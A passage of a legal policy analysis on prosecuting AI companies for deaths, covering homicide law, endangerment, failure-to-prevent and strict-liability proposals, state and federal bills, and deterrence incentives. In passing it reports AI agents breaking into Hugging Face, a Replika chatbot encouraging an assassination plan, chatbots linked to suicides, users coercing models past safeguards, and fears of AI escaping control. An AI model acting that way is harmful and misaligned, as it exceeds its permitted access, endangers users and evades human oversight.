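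Homicide statutes forbid causing death in a blameworthy state of mind, whatever the means, and courts have applied them to deaths caused by cars, contaminated medicines and telephone calls without waiting for new legislation. In *United States v. Lanier* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a prosecutor does not need an earlier case with the same facts if existing law made it reasonably clear that the conduct was criminal. Someone who consciously disregards a serious danger to life would therefore have a weak claim that the law gave no fair warning.

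A developer's better argument is that no statute or settled custom specifies how much testing is enough before a release. But the same is true of the care required in many careless killings. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), Justice Holmes wrote that the law is full of cases where "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some question of degree, and he gave homicide as an example.

Fair notice would be a serious defence if a court changed homicide law in order to convict. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), the Supreme Court reversed the trespass convictions of two Black students who had sat at a segregated lunch counter, because South Carolina's courts had broadened the statute after the sit-in. In *Rogers v. Tennessee* (2001), the Court allowed a state court to abolish retroactively the rule that a victim must die within a year and a day, because the change was not unexpected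 and indefensible in light of earlier law. Convicting a company of killing 280 people whom nobody can identify would be a much bigger change, so a court that wanted to allow it might have to apply the new rule only to later cases.

### Does following the rules protect a company?

Compliance with safety rules and official approval are normally evidence of care, not a complete defence. In November 1942 a fire at the Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston killed 492 people. A fire inspector had passed the club eight days earlier, but some of its exits were locked or hidden. A jury convicted the owner, Barnett Welansky, of involuntary manslaughter, although he had been in hospital on the night of the fire. The state's highest court upheld the verdict in 1944.

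Precautions can still decide a case. In the radio host's suit against OpenAI, the Georgia court treated the company's extensive efforts to reduce false statements as showing that it had not been negligent, according to Quinn Emanuel. But the precautions have to address the danger that caused the death, so an audit for biological weapons would not help in a suicide case. California's SB 243, which Tran discusses, is more relevant there because it requires companion chatbots to have crisis-prevention protocols. A company could cite its compliance as good evidence of care, and a prosecutor could cite a violation as a failure to meet a written standard.

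The one true defence in this area is reliance on official assurances. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish someone for doing what its officials told them was lawful. The Model Penal Code has a similar rule for people who reasonably rely on an official interpretation of the law. A regulator's silence or a clean report from a private auditor would not be enough.

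### Companies in another state

Most large American AI companies are based in California, but a state can usually charge a company based elsewhere over a death within its borders. Section 1.03 of the Model Penal Code requires only that either the conduct or the result happened in the state, and in a homicide the result is the death or the injury that caused it. Florida could therefore charge a Californian company over the Tallahassee shooting, and Texas could charge it over Sam Nelson's death.

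Executives are harder to bring to trial. The Constitution requires governors to hand over people who have fled from another state, but an executive who made every decision in San Francisco has not fled from Florida. Under a uniform act that most states have adopted, the governor may choose whether to surrender such a person. In 2025 New York's governor refused to surrender a doctor whom Louisiana had charged with prescribing abortion pills to someone in that state. California's governor could likewise refuse to surrender an AI executive.

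State borders also make diffuse deaths harder to prove. Suppose the hypothetical chatbot's users were all American and spread across the states in proportion to population. Florida has about 7 percent of the population, so it would have about 970 of the 14,280 suicides and 19 of the 280 extra ones. Chance typically moves a count of that size by about 30 from one year to the next, so the 19 could not be detected in Florida's death records. Its prosecutors would have to rely on a national study to show that anyone in their state had died because of the chatbot.

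## Would a new offence work better than homicide?

A new offence would probably work better than homicide for diffuse deaths, provided that legislators dropped the need to identify a victim. They could make it a crime for a company to endanger people, fail to prevent harm, cause harm regardless of fault, or build or run a prohibited kind of system. If the offence were failing to prevent harm or causing harm regardless of fault, a prosecutor would still have to prove that the company's system caused harm, so much of the difficulty with diffuse deaths would remain unless the statute dealt with it.

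### Reckless endangerment

Reckless endangerment is already a crime in most American states. Under section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code, it is a misdemeanour to engage recklessly in conduct that "places or may place another person in danger" of death or serious injury. The prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone was hurt, so a man who shoots at random into a crowded park is guilty even if he hits no one. New York also has a felony version, with a maximum of seven years in prison, for people who create a grave risk of death with depraved indifference to human life.

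Under a new offence, the prosecutor would still have to prove that the company consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so the company would keep most of the defences it has in a manslaughter case. The prosecutor would not have to connect that risk to a death.

Some people fear that an AI system could escape human control and kill enormous numbers of people, and they think that building one may already be reckless endangerment. A contractor who builds a bridge with bad steel endangers drivers long before the bridge falls. The heads of the leading AI companies have publicly ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. If jurors accepted that a project had even a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, they would very likely call the risk substantial.

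The prosecutor would struggle to prove that the chance was 1 percent. Engineers can calculate how much weight a steel beam will bear because they have watched beams fail. Estimates of extinction risk, by contrast, are judgements that differ enormously between experts and can't be checked against a past disaster. A judge might keep them from the jury as unreliable expert evidence.

Some courts also require actual danger. In *Commonwealth v. Trowbridge* (1978), a Pennsylvania appeals court held that merely pointing an unloaded gun at someone was not reckless endangerment, because the defendant had no ability to inflict harm. A defence lawyer would compare a model not yet capable of causing a catastrophe to an unloaded gun. The prosecutor could answer that the developer does not know whether the model is capable of causing one, and that the Code covers conduct that "may place" people in danger.

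A charge would be much easier to bring over a danger that has already hurt people. Families have evidence of deaths after chatbot conversations, so a judge would not have to speculate about whether a chatbot without a suicide safeguard can endanger its users.

Canada has an offence that fits danger to the public better than homicide does. Under section 180 of its Criminal Code, a person commits a common nuisance by endangering the lives, safety or health of the public through an unlawful act or a failure to carry out a legal duty. The prosecutor would have to identify the unlawful act or the duty, which is easier where legislators have written safety rules for AI.

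### Failure to prevent harm

Slabe, who led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences as a policy adviser in Australia, proposed a new corporate crime in August 2026. The prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold in the statute, and that the company had developed and deployed the system. Using a system inside the company would count as deploying it. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the system, or anyone at the company, knew or intended anything. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it.

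Slabe's main example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face dealt with it through a partnership instead of a lawsuit.

Slabe modelled his proposed offence on section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that section, a large organisation is guilty if an employee or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless it proves on the balance of probabilities that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Slabe puts this burden on the company because the company has the evidence.

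The British offence requires an underlying fraud by a human being who acted dishonestly. Slabe's offence requires no underlying crime, so a prosecutor would not have to match a program's conduct to the legal definition of hacking or murder. But the harm threshold would then be the main thing separating a crime from a mishap, and Slabe does not propose a figure.

English jurors have taken this kind of defence seriously but have not always accepted it. Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about 30 employees, reported bribes that its managing director had paid. Its lawyers argued that so small a firm did not need elaborate controls. In 2018 a jury convicted it of failing to prevent bribery.

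An American company would probably argue that a law requiring it to prove it was careful breaches the rule in *Winship* that the state must prove every element of a crime. But in *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court let a state require a murder defendant to prove he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance, because the state's definition of murder did not include the absence of such disturbance. Slabe's offence would use the same technique. The Court also said the technique has limits, and a company's lawyers would quote Slabe's description of his proposal as "a negligence offense with the onus of persuasion reversed" to argue that his offence exceeds them.

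Slabe compares his proposed offence with an existing American one that demands less of companies. Federal law makes it a crime to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, and TD Bank pleaded guilty to a charge of this kind in 2024. Slabe's offence would not require proof of wilfulness.

Slabe's view that a responsible lab "would have little to worry about" is doubtful while there are few settled standards for testing AI systems, because jurors would be judging the precautions after they had failed. His wording would also exempt a business that runs somebody else's model, even if it had removed the developer's safeguards, because the business has deployed the model but not developed it.

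### Strict criminal liability

Under strict criminal liability, a company would be guilty of causing harm however careful it had been. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, proposes offences of this kind for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risk. He wants to close what the philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004. If a machine behaves in ways its maker could not foresee, the maker is hard to blame, and society must either ban the machine or accept harm for which nobody is responsible.

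Krook is mainly concerned with AI agents that hire people online to carry out parts of a crime. The person who delivers a package may not know what is in it, the agent has no guilty mind in law, and the user may have asked for something legal.

Krook also describes Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence in 2021. Chail had told his chatbot on the Replika app that he planned to assassinate the Queen, and it had replied, "That's very wise." Krook thinks a human friend who said this would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since an English court has suggested that even saying "oh goody" to a man who says he will kill his wife can be enough encouragement. But Chail hurt nobody, so an offence of causing harm would not have applied to Replika's maker unless the statute also covered encouragement.

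*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an essay posted online in 2026, goes further. It would make the company that deployed an AI system liable for whatever the system did, and a court would assess the system's intent as though it were a person. This is close to Diamantis's proposal to treat algorithms as employees. The essay's best argument, which also applies to Slabe's defence, is that a company that can escape liability by proving it was careful will spend some of its money on paperwork instead of on reducing harm.

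One reader replied that an owner whose dog bites someone should pay the medical bills, but that it would be "deranged" to treat him as though he had bitten the victim himself. Another suggested outlawing the offending model for a time instead. A third objected that this would amount to a ban on AI models, because users can coerce any model into doing something illegal. Several asked what a criminal fine would add to an award of damages.

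Slabe answers that a conviction publicly condemns the company, while damages only move money between two parties. A court can also order a convicted company to withdraw a model or run a supervised compliance programme. He opposes strict liability for serious crimes because the condemnation would mean less if a company could be convicted even when it was ready to prove that it had done everything right. He would accept strict liability for regulatory breaches, such as missing a reporting deadline or releasing a model without a required audit.

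Under the rule, it also would not matter whether the risk was justified. If a chatbot caused 280 suicides and prevented 400 others, its maker would be guilty and could not argue in its defence that its users were safer on the whole.

In *R v Sault Ste Marie* (1978), a case about a city's pollution of a river, the Supreme Court of Canada held that for regulatory offences the prosecutor normally has to prove only the forbidden act, but the defendant can avoid conviction by proving reasonable care. In 1985 the same court ruled that a legislature cannot send people to prison for an offence that allows no such defence. Slabe's design would be familiar to a Canadian judge, but Krook's would be hard to enforce against executives in Canada.

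### Florida's proposal and the Tennessee bill

On 8 September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a plan for criminal penalties against companies whose AI products participate in crimes. According to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), the plan could cover any business that owns, controls or distributes the system, including one with practical control over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. Penalties would include fines, payments to victims and court-ordered monitoring. *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes* (2026) adds that a company could have its activity in the state suspended, and that legislators will not consider a bill before their regular session in March 2027, barring a special session.

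Uthmeier's office did not publish a draft or say what knowledge or intent a prosecutor would have to prove. Florida's accomplice law already covers a company that intends to help a criminal, so if the new offence also required intent, it would add little except penalties. If it required no mental state and allowed no defence, a company would be guilty whenever its chatbot gave a murderer useful answers, even if he had worked hard to defeat its safeguards.

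The plan would help prosecutors most in cases like the Florida State University shooting. Prosecutors would have to prove that ChatGPT participated in the crime, but perhaps not that the victims would have lived without it. The plan would help much less with suicide, which is not a crime in Florida. Deliberately assisting a suicide is a crime, but a chatbot that slowly made its users more hopeless would probably not be doing that. Uthmeier wants to deal with dangerous medical advice separately, through rules he would develop with the state's Board of Medicine.

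As introduced, Tennessee bill SB 1493 would make it a Class A felony, the state's most serious class below first-degree murder, to knowingly train an AI system to encourage suicide or criminal homicide. It would also forbid training a system to develop an emotional relationship with a user. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone died, but almost no company knowingly trains a chatbot to encourage suicide. Companies do train chatbots to be warm and agreeable, so the ban on training for emotional relationships would affect far more of them, including many whose products have harmed nobody.

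Other state bills on companion chatbots leave enforcement to the civil courts. The Florida Senate's *Interactions with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises one filed in December 2025, which would require safety protocols and age checks and treat a violation as an unfair business practice.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would ban developing or deploying an AI system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders' office, individuals would face up to 20 years in prison and companies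 would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. The summary compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The bill also covers precursors. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one of six listed traits. These include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Both reckless and intentional violations would be crimes.

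Reason objects that the sponsors' press release attributes both abilities to today's models, so the bill would outlaw systems that companies already run. The sponsors might accept that, since they want to pause advanced development. But people could then face prison for possessing or funding existing products, even though the dispute is about future danger.

A developer would probably also argue that the bill is too vague because it defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, though the bill's list of six traits would make it easier to defend. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered felonies with a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime instead of looking at what the defendant had done. The Court added that it did not doubt the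 constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct, as endangerment statutes do.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has urged the Senate to create an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but he opposes the permanent ban. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he writes that the proposal "clearly goes too far". The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), and had not passed by early December. For the next Congress, Casar now favours a narrower bill against AI that designs and builds better AI.

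### The 280 deaths under each offence

In the hypothetical case, a chatbot with 100 million users causes 280 suicides a year on top of an expected 14,000, and nobody can tell which deaths it caused.

| Offence | Fault | Must the chatbot have caused a death? | Could it cover the 280 deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manslaughter | Prosecutor proves recklessness or gross negligence | Yes, usually of an identified person | Almost certainly not |
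| Reckless endangerment | Prosecutor proves recklessness | No, but it must have put people in danger | Possibly |
| Failure to prevent (Slabe) | Company must prove reasonable precautions | Yes, if death is the harm charged | Only if a statistical total is enough |
| Strict liability | None | Yes, if death is the harm charged | Only if a statistical total is enough |
| Florida's proposal | Not yet specified | No, but it must have participated in a crime | Mostly not |
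| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Recklessness is enough | No | Not as deaths |

Among existing crimes, endangerment comes closest to fitting these deaths. Prosecution and defence would still dispute whether a tiny added risk to each user is substantial when the total risk is large, but a legislature could settle this by making it a crime to endanger the public. The prosecution's case would be much stronger if the company had flagged its suicidal users and knew how dangerous the chatbot's answers were to them.

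Under endangerment law, the prosecutor would not have to identify who died because of the chatbot. She would still have to prove that it put lives at risk, and no study has measured an effect of this size on suicide.

Slabe does not address whether a prosecutor could meet his harm threshold with an estimated total. A legislature could easily allow this, but the uncertainty would then matter a great deal. Suppose the threshold was 100 deaths. Even if statisticians knew the normal suicide rate exactly, chance typically moves a yearly count of 14,000 by about 118. The estimate of 280 would therefore have a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 50 to 510, and the probability that the true number was above 100 would be about 94 percent. Judges tend to place proof beyond reasonable doubt near that level, but the figure does not account for any defence challenge to how the experts arrived at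 the normal rate.

Strict liability would remove the need to prove the company's state of mind, but that was never what made these deaths hard to prosecute, so the same difficulty would remain. The superintelligence ban avoids it because the offence doesn't depend on deaths. Under the ban, the company would be guilty only if the chatbot ran on a model with a forbidden trait, regardless of whether any users had been harmed or had died.

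### Civil alternatives

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes a model bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that would make frontier developers strictly liable in damages for catastrophic harm. The bill's definition of catastrophic harm includes the deaths of 100 or more people in one event or over any 12-month period, so it would cover the 280 deaths. The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, counts only single incidents.

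Under the model bill, a victim would not have to prove that the AI model was defective or the developer careless, and the developer could not argue that the AI model had acted on its own. A developer that published a model for download would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes. Businesses that merely use a developer's model would be exempt.

A family would presumably still have to prove that the chatbot caused their relative's death, and the probability that it did is only about 2 percent. The bill also lets attorneys general seek civil penalties. A state could argue that the total was enough for a penalty, and would need to show only that it was more likely than not above 100.

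California and New York regulate safety practices instead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state has to prove only that the company broke a rule, not that it caused a death. But the laws are mainly about catastrophes, which California defines by harm from a single incident, so a developer could comply fully while its chatbot slightly raised the suicide rate.

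Penalties would be far higher under S. 2938, a federal bill from 2025. According to the text on congress.wiki, a company that deployed an advanced AI system without taking part in a government evaluation programme would pay at least $1 million a day.

### Bills that would shield developers

Some bills would protect developers from liability instead. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would give developers immunity from civil suits over mistakes that professionals such as doctors make while using their products, if the developers published certain information about those products. It would not protect reckless developers. Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill that OpenAI supported, would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", including the deaths of 100 or more people, if they published safety reports and did not cause the harm intentionally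 or recklessly.

The *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (Congress Docket, 2025) is a House bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. It is not a liability shield as such, and the last step Congress Docket lists is its referral to committees in December 2025.

The RISE Act would not affect criminal charges, and the Illinois bill's exception for recklessness would still allow a charge of reckless manslaughter. The Illinois bill could matter more to a new failure-to-prevent offence, because such a crime is close to negligence. If both became law, a developer could argue that its published safety reports protected it from the new charge even though its precautions had been unreasonable.

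## How would the threat of prosecution change what developers do?

Homicide law protects people mainly by deterring companies from carelessness before anyone dies. The threat of prosecution might make AI developers more careful, but it might also give them a reason not to look for dangers in their own models. The result depends largely on whether a company that tests its models and acts on what it finds is clearly better off than one that does neither.

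### The expected penalty

Economists usually start with the expected penalty, which is the chance of conviction multiplied by what a conviction would cost the company. Suppose a company could spend $200 million and three months fixing a fault in a new model, or release the model now with a 2 percent chance of a conviction that would cost it $5 billion. The expected penalty is $100 million, so a company that cared only about money would release the model. It would fix the fault if the cost of conviction rose to $15 billion or the chance rose to 6 percent, because either change would raise the expected penalty to $300 million.

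The chance of a homicide conviction for diffuse deaths is close to zero, so even an enormous fine would do little to deter developers. The threat of prosecution would therefore push companies to spend on preventing deaths that could be traced to a transcript. A developer might work hard to stop its chatbot from discussing suicide methods, but do little about the gloomy, agreeable conversations that could be harming more people.

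The threat could also make companies too cautious. A prosecutor can charge a company over deaths its chatbot caused, but not over rescues it failed to make. A company that feared prosecution would probably install the hypothetical safeguard that ends any conversation about suicide, even though doing so would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

Doctors seem to respond to lawsuits in a similar way. In 1996 the economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan compared elderly heart patients in American states that had limited malpractice liability with those in states that had not. The limits cut hospital spending by 5 to 9 percent, and patients did no worse. Apparently, some of the treatment doctors gave under the threat of lawsuits had not helped patients.

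### What a prosecution adds to a lawsuit

Families can already sue AI companies for damages, so the threat of prosecution would change developers' behaviour only through what it adds, such as public condemnation. *Battle for Our Souls* (Arlen and Kornhauser, 2023) draws on psychology to argue that the law deters people by expressing society's disapproval as well as by imposing penalties.

The damage to a company's reputation seems to depend on who its victims are. The economist Jonathan Karpoff and his colleagues estimated that American companies caught falsifying their accounts lost about seven and a half times as much through damaged reputations as they paid in penalties. Companies caught breaking environmental laws lost little beyond the legal costs. Investors apparently avoid companies that have lied to them but care much less about companies whose pollution harmed other people. If customers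 think the same way, a developer's reputation would suffer more from a chatbot that harmed its own users than from one that helped a gunman shoot strangers.

Prosecution also brings the possibility of prison. A company can pay an executive's legal fees and often her damages, but nobody can serve her sentence for her. The threat is weaker in large companies, where prosecutors rarely find one person whose decisions led to the death.

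Prosecutors can also get evidence sooner than families can. A grand jury can demand company records before anyone files a charge, while a family normally has to sue and defeat a motion to dismiss first. As Arlen and Kraakman (1997) explain in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, a company cannot use the right against self-incrimination to withhold its records. Its employees do have that right, so once a criminal investigation starts, their lawyers may tell them to stop talking, even to colleagues trying to find out what went wrong.

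Finally, a criminal court can supervise the company afterwards. Purdue's restructuring was an extreme case, and the record of ordinary supervision is mixed. PG&E spent five years on probation under a federal judge, William Alsup, after its conviction over the 2010 gas explosion. When the probation ended in January 2022, Alsup wrote that PG&E had started at least 31 wildfires during those years, killing 113 people, and called the company "a continuing menace to California". A judge supervising an AI company would also lack an agreed measure of a safe model.

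### When testing raises the penalty

The simple model assumes that a company can affect its chance of conviction only by behaving better. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, showed that this assumption can fail when a company is guilty of every crime its employees commit at work. Monitoring employees deters some crimes, but it also makes the remaining crimes easier for prosecutors to discover and prove. If the second effect is larger, the company is better off not monitoring.

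In an example from Arlen and Kraakman, five employees break the law if the company doesn't monitor them, and the authorities detect one in five of the offences, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the authorities detect half of the offences, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring.

The same thing can happen when an AI company tests a model. Suppose that testing cuts the yearly chance of a fatal failure from 10 percent to 6 percent. The tests also create a record of what the company knew, which raises the chance of a conviction after a fatal failure from 10 percent to 40 percent. The fine is $5 billion.

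| Company's position | Chance of a fatal failure | Chance of conviction after one | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not test | 10% | 10% | $50 million |
| Tests | 6% | 40% | $120 million |
| Tests, and the law gives careful companies a defence | 6% | 5% | $15 million |

Without the defence, testing makes the model safer but adds $70 million to the company's expected penalties. Raising the fine to $10 billion would increase that extra penalty to $140 million. On these figures, testing lowers the expected penalty only if the chance of conviction after a failure is below about 17 percent.

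A defence of reasonable precautions reverses the incentive, because testing now saves the company $35 million in expected penalties. Slabe's proposed offence would include such a defence, which the company would have to prove.

Test results would make a conviction more likely mainly for a company that found a fault and released the model anyway, and homicide law is supposed to punish that conduct. A company that found a fault, fixed it and then suffered a different failure would have good evidence that it was not reckless. So the requirement of recklessness already gives careful companies some protection.

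Testing protects a company least under respondeat superior, because one manager who ignored one result could make the company guilty despite an excellent testing programme. Every large testing programme produces some alarming results, and a prosecutor will read them knowing which danger later materialised. Lawyers who foresee this may advise engineers to write less down, or to send their worries to the legal department, where the company can try to keep them confidential.

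A complete defence would also leave careful companies with no financial reason to ask whether they should sell a product so widely, because they would never pay for the deaths it causes. Arlen and Kraakman therefore prefer a mixed system in which every company pays something for the harm and companies that police themselves pay much less. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen explains that a company that did everything right would face civil penalties but no criminal liability.

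Civil damages can also offset the perverse effect. Suppose the AI company had to pay victims' families $2 billion after any fatal failure, whether or not it had been careless. Its expected damages would be $200 million a year without testing and $120 million with it. Adding the expected fines, and leaving out the defence, the total would be $250 million without testing and $240 million with it. Testing would then save the company money only if it cost less than $10 million.

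All these schemes require a court to judge how much testing is enough. If the court sets the standard too low, companies will test too little, and if the standard is unpredictable, they may test too much or give up. Arlen and Kraakman still think even a poorly specified duty is better than a rule that ignores precautions, because it will lead companies to do at least some monitoring.

### Why the problem may be worse for AI

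Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, makes a similar argument about damages suits. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), he largely defends negligence law as a way of governing AI companies, but warns that the threat of liability discourages them from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. A company that tests its model can cite the tests as proof of care, but the tests can also become evidence that the model causes harm and that the company knew, which can expose it to punitive damages.

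Makers of drugs, cars and chemicals face the same temptation, but regulators can compel them to test and report. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is more troubling with AI because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks. Most of the expertise is inside the companies, and some of the worst dangers, such as an AI system escaping human control, are still poorly understood.

The threat of a homicide charge could give developers more reason to avoid testing for dangers. In a negligence suit, proof that the company knew of the danger mostly raises the damages. A manslaughter charge based on recklessness requires that proof, so an internal warning can decide whether the company is convicted. Deliberate ignorance is still legally risky, but a prosecutor would find it much harder to prove that a company should have run a test than that it ran one and ignored the result.

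Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate and disclose harms, or that do not hire independent evaluators. Legislatures could also make directors personally liable for a catastrophe if the company had not hired independent evaluators. He doubts that these changes would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks and let outsiders check that they do. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that it might be too early for such regulation, but he changed his mind because he thinks highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging.

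### Error reports in medicine and aviation

Hospitals and airlines have struggled with this problem for decades, because they depend on staff to report their own mistakes. In December 2017 a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, RaDonda Vaught, gave a 75-year-old patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. Vaught reported the mistake at once. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge the hospital. Nursing organisations warned that nurses would stop reporting errors, but this is hard to measure because nobody can count the errors that go unreported.

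Danish air traffic control provides better evidence. Controllers there used to risk punishment and publicity if they reported an incident. A law that took effect in 2001 made reporting compulsory and confidential, and protected them from punishment if they reported. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Much of the increase came from kinds of incident that the old system had hardly covered. But reports of aircraft flying too close together, which it had covered, roughly tripled. The number of such incidents is unlikely to have tripled, so controllers were probably reporting more of them.

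The Danish figures come from one small service before and after one reform. Because the reform changed several things at once, the figures do not show how much of the rise came from removing the threat of punishment rather than from making reports compulsory. They also concern penalties for individual workers, who have more to fear from a report than a company does.

In a 1996 study of eight American hospital units, the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson found that the best-led teams had higher recorded rates of medication errors, the opposite of what she had expected. The likely explanation was that nurses on those teams were more willing to talk about mistakes. An AI company that has recorded many incidents may likewise be safer than a competitor that has recorded few, although a jury would probably assume the opposite.

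Most protected reporting systems have limits. American pilots can report incidents confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator will not use the reports to punish them, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar arrangement for AI could bar the use of near-miss reports as evidence while leaving deaths open to prosecution. This would remove some of the fear of prosecution. But a near-miss report is the best proof that a company had been warned, so protecting these reports would make some reckless companies harder to convict.

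### Does punishing companies work?

The most direct evidence on corporate crime gives little support for relying on punishment alone. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of laws, punishments, regulation and mixtures of these. Among the single approaches, only regulation had a significant deterrent effect on companies, and that effect was not consistent across types of study. Mixtures consistently deterred both companies and individuals. The review recommends regular inspections with a cooperative or educational element.

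*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier review by much of the same team, covers punishment in more detail. It found that fines, prosecutions and similar penalties tended to reduce offending, but few of the effects were statistically significant, and some measures seemed to increase offending. Studies with weaker designs found stronger deterrent effects, which usually means that better research would find smaller ones.

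These reviews provide little evidence about homicide. They mostly cover crimes such as pollution, price-fixing and tax offences, and many of the studies look at small penalties. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which catalogues such research, rates its confidence in the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues as "low". The finding that punishment had few significant effects could mean that punishment does not work, or that companies seldom face enough of it for researchers to detect an effect.

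Between 2012 and 2013 all but two Australian jurisdictions adopted common workplace safety laws that broadened employers' duties, introduced criminal enforcement and raised penalties. *Higher penalties, broader definitions, and national standards* (Bilgrami, Cutler and Sinha, 2025) compared them with the two that did not and found no overall fall in the chance that a worker received compensation for an injury. But compensation claims are a poor guide to deaths, which are far rarer, and a company that fears prosecution may guard against fatal accidents without doing much to prevent less serious injuries.

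*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* is somewhat more encouraging about laws aimed at particular hazards. It reviews eight American studies, which followed injuries for 6 to 21 years. Several found fewer deaths after new rules on trenches, falls or dangerous machinery, though the researchers could not attribute all of the decline to the rules.

Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of a corporate manslaughter law on deaths. British workplace deaths had been falling for decades before the 2007 Act, and any effect of an Act that produced 29 convictions in its first dozen years of prosecutions would be hard to detect in the figures. Australian legislators also disagree about what such laws achieve. According to NSW Parliament's *Industrial manslaughter laws*, supporters say that existing offences do not deter gross negligence enough, while critics say that an offence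 triggered by a death interferes with a system designed to control risks beforehand. New South Wales had only four successful prosecutions for its most serious safety offence after 2012, all against companies.

Two other American studies suggest that inspections and publicity can make workplaces safer. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had chosen at random for safety inspections with 409 similar ones that it had not. The inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injuries afterwards. Johnson later studied the federal safety agency's practice of issuing a press release when a penalty passed a certain size. After a press release, nearby workplaces in the same industry broke fewer rules, and he calculated that the agency would need 210 more inspections to achieve the same effect.

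The second result is encouraging for prosecutors, because a manslaughter charge against an AI company would get far more publicity than a safety fine. But both results concern rules that inspectors can check. An employer who reads that a rival was fined for missing guard rails knows what to fix, while a developer that reads about a manslaughter charge may not know which safeguard would have prevented it.

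Criminal charges may also add little deterrence beyond well-designed civil penalties. Khanna concludes in *Politics and Corporate Crime Legislation* that earlier studies give little reason to think corporate criminal liability deters much more than civil liability.

### Settlements instead of trials

Since 1991, US federal sentencing guidelines have tried to solve Arlen's problem by offering lower fines to companies that run good compliance programmes, report their own crimes and cooperate with prosecutors. *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Arlen, 2012) argues that the discounts are too small to make reporting worthwhile, especially for large companies whose managers took part in the crime. It cites evidence that crimes at publicly traded companies lasted as long after the guidelines as before, which suggests that companies did not get better at detecting them.

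In 1999 federal prosecutors went further and began sparing cooperative companies from conviction altogether, through deferred prosecution agreements like Cruise's or through non-prosecution agreements, which involve no charge. The strongest argument for such deals is what happened to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Its 2002 conviction for obstructing justice destroyed the firm, which had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later.

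Boeing entered a deferred prosecution agreement after mass deaths caused partly by software. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control program repeatedly pushed their noses down. Prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to deceive the aviation regulator about the program, but not with homicide. The agreement, reached in January 2021, was worth $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines.

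In 2024 the Justice Department said that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the terms. The department then agreed to drop the charge in return for a new package worth $1.1 billion. O'Connor had earlier found that the passengers would not have died without the deception, and had said that the offence might be "the deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history". He reluctantly allowed the dismissal in November 2025, so no jury heard the case against the company.

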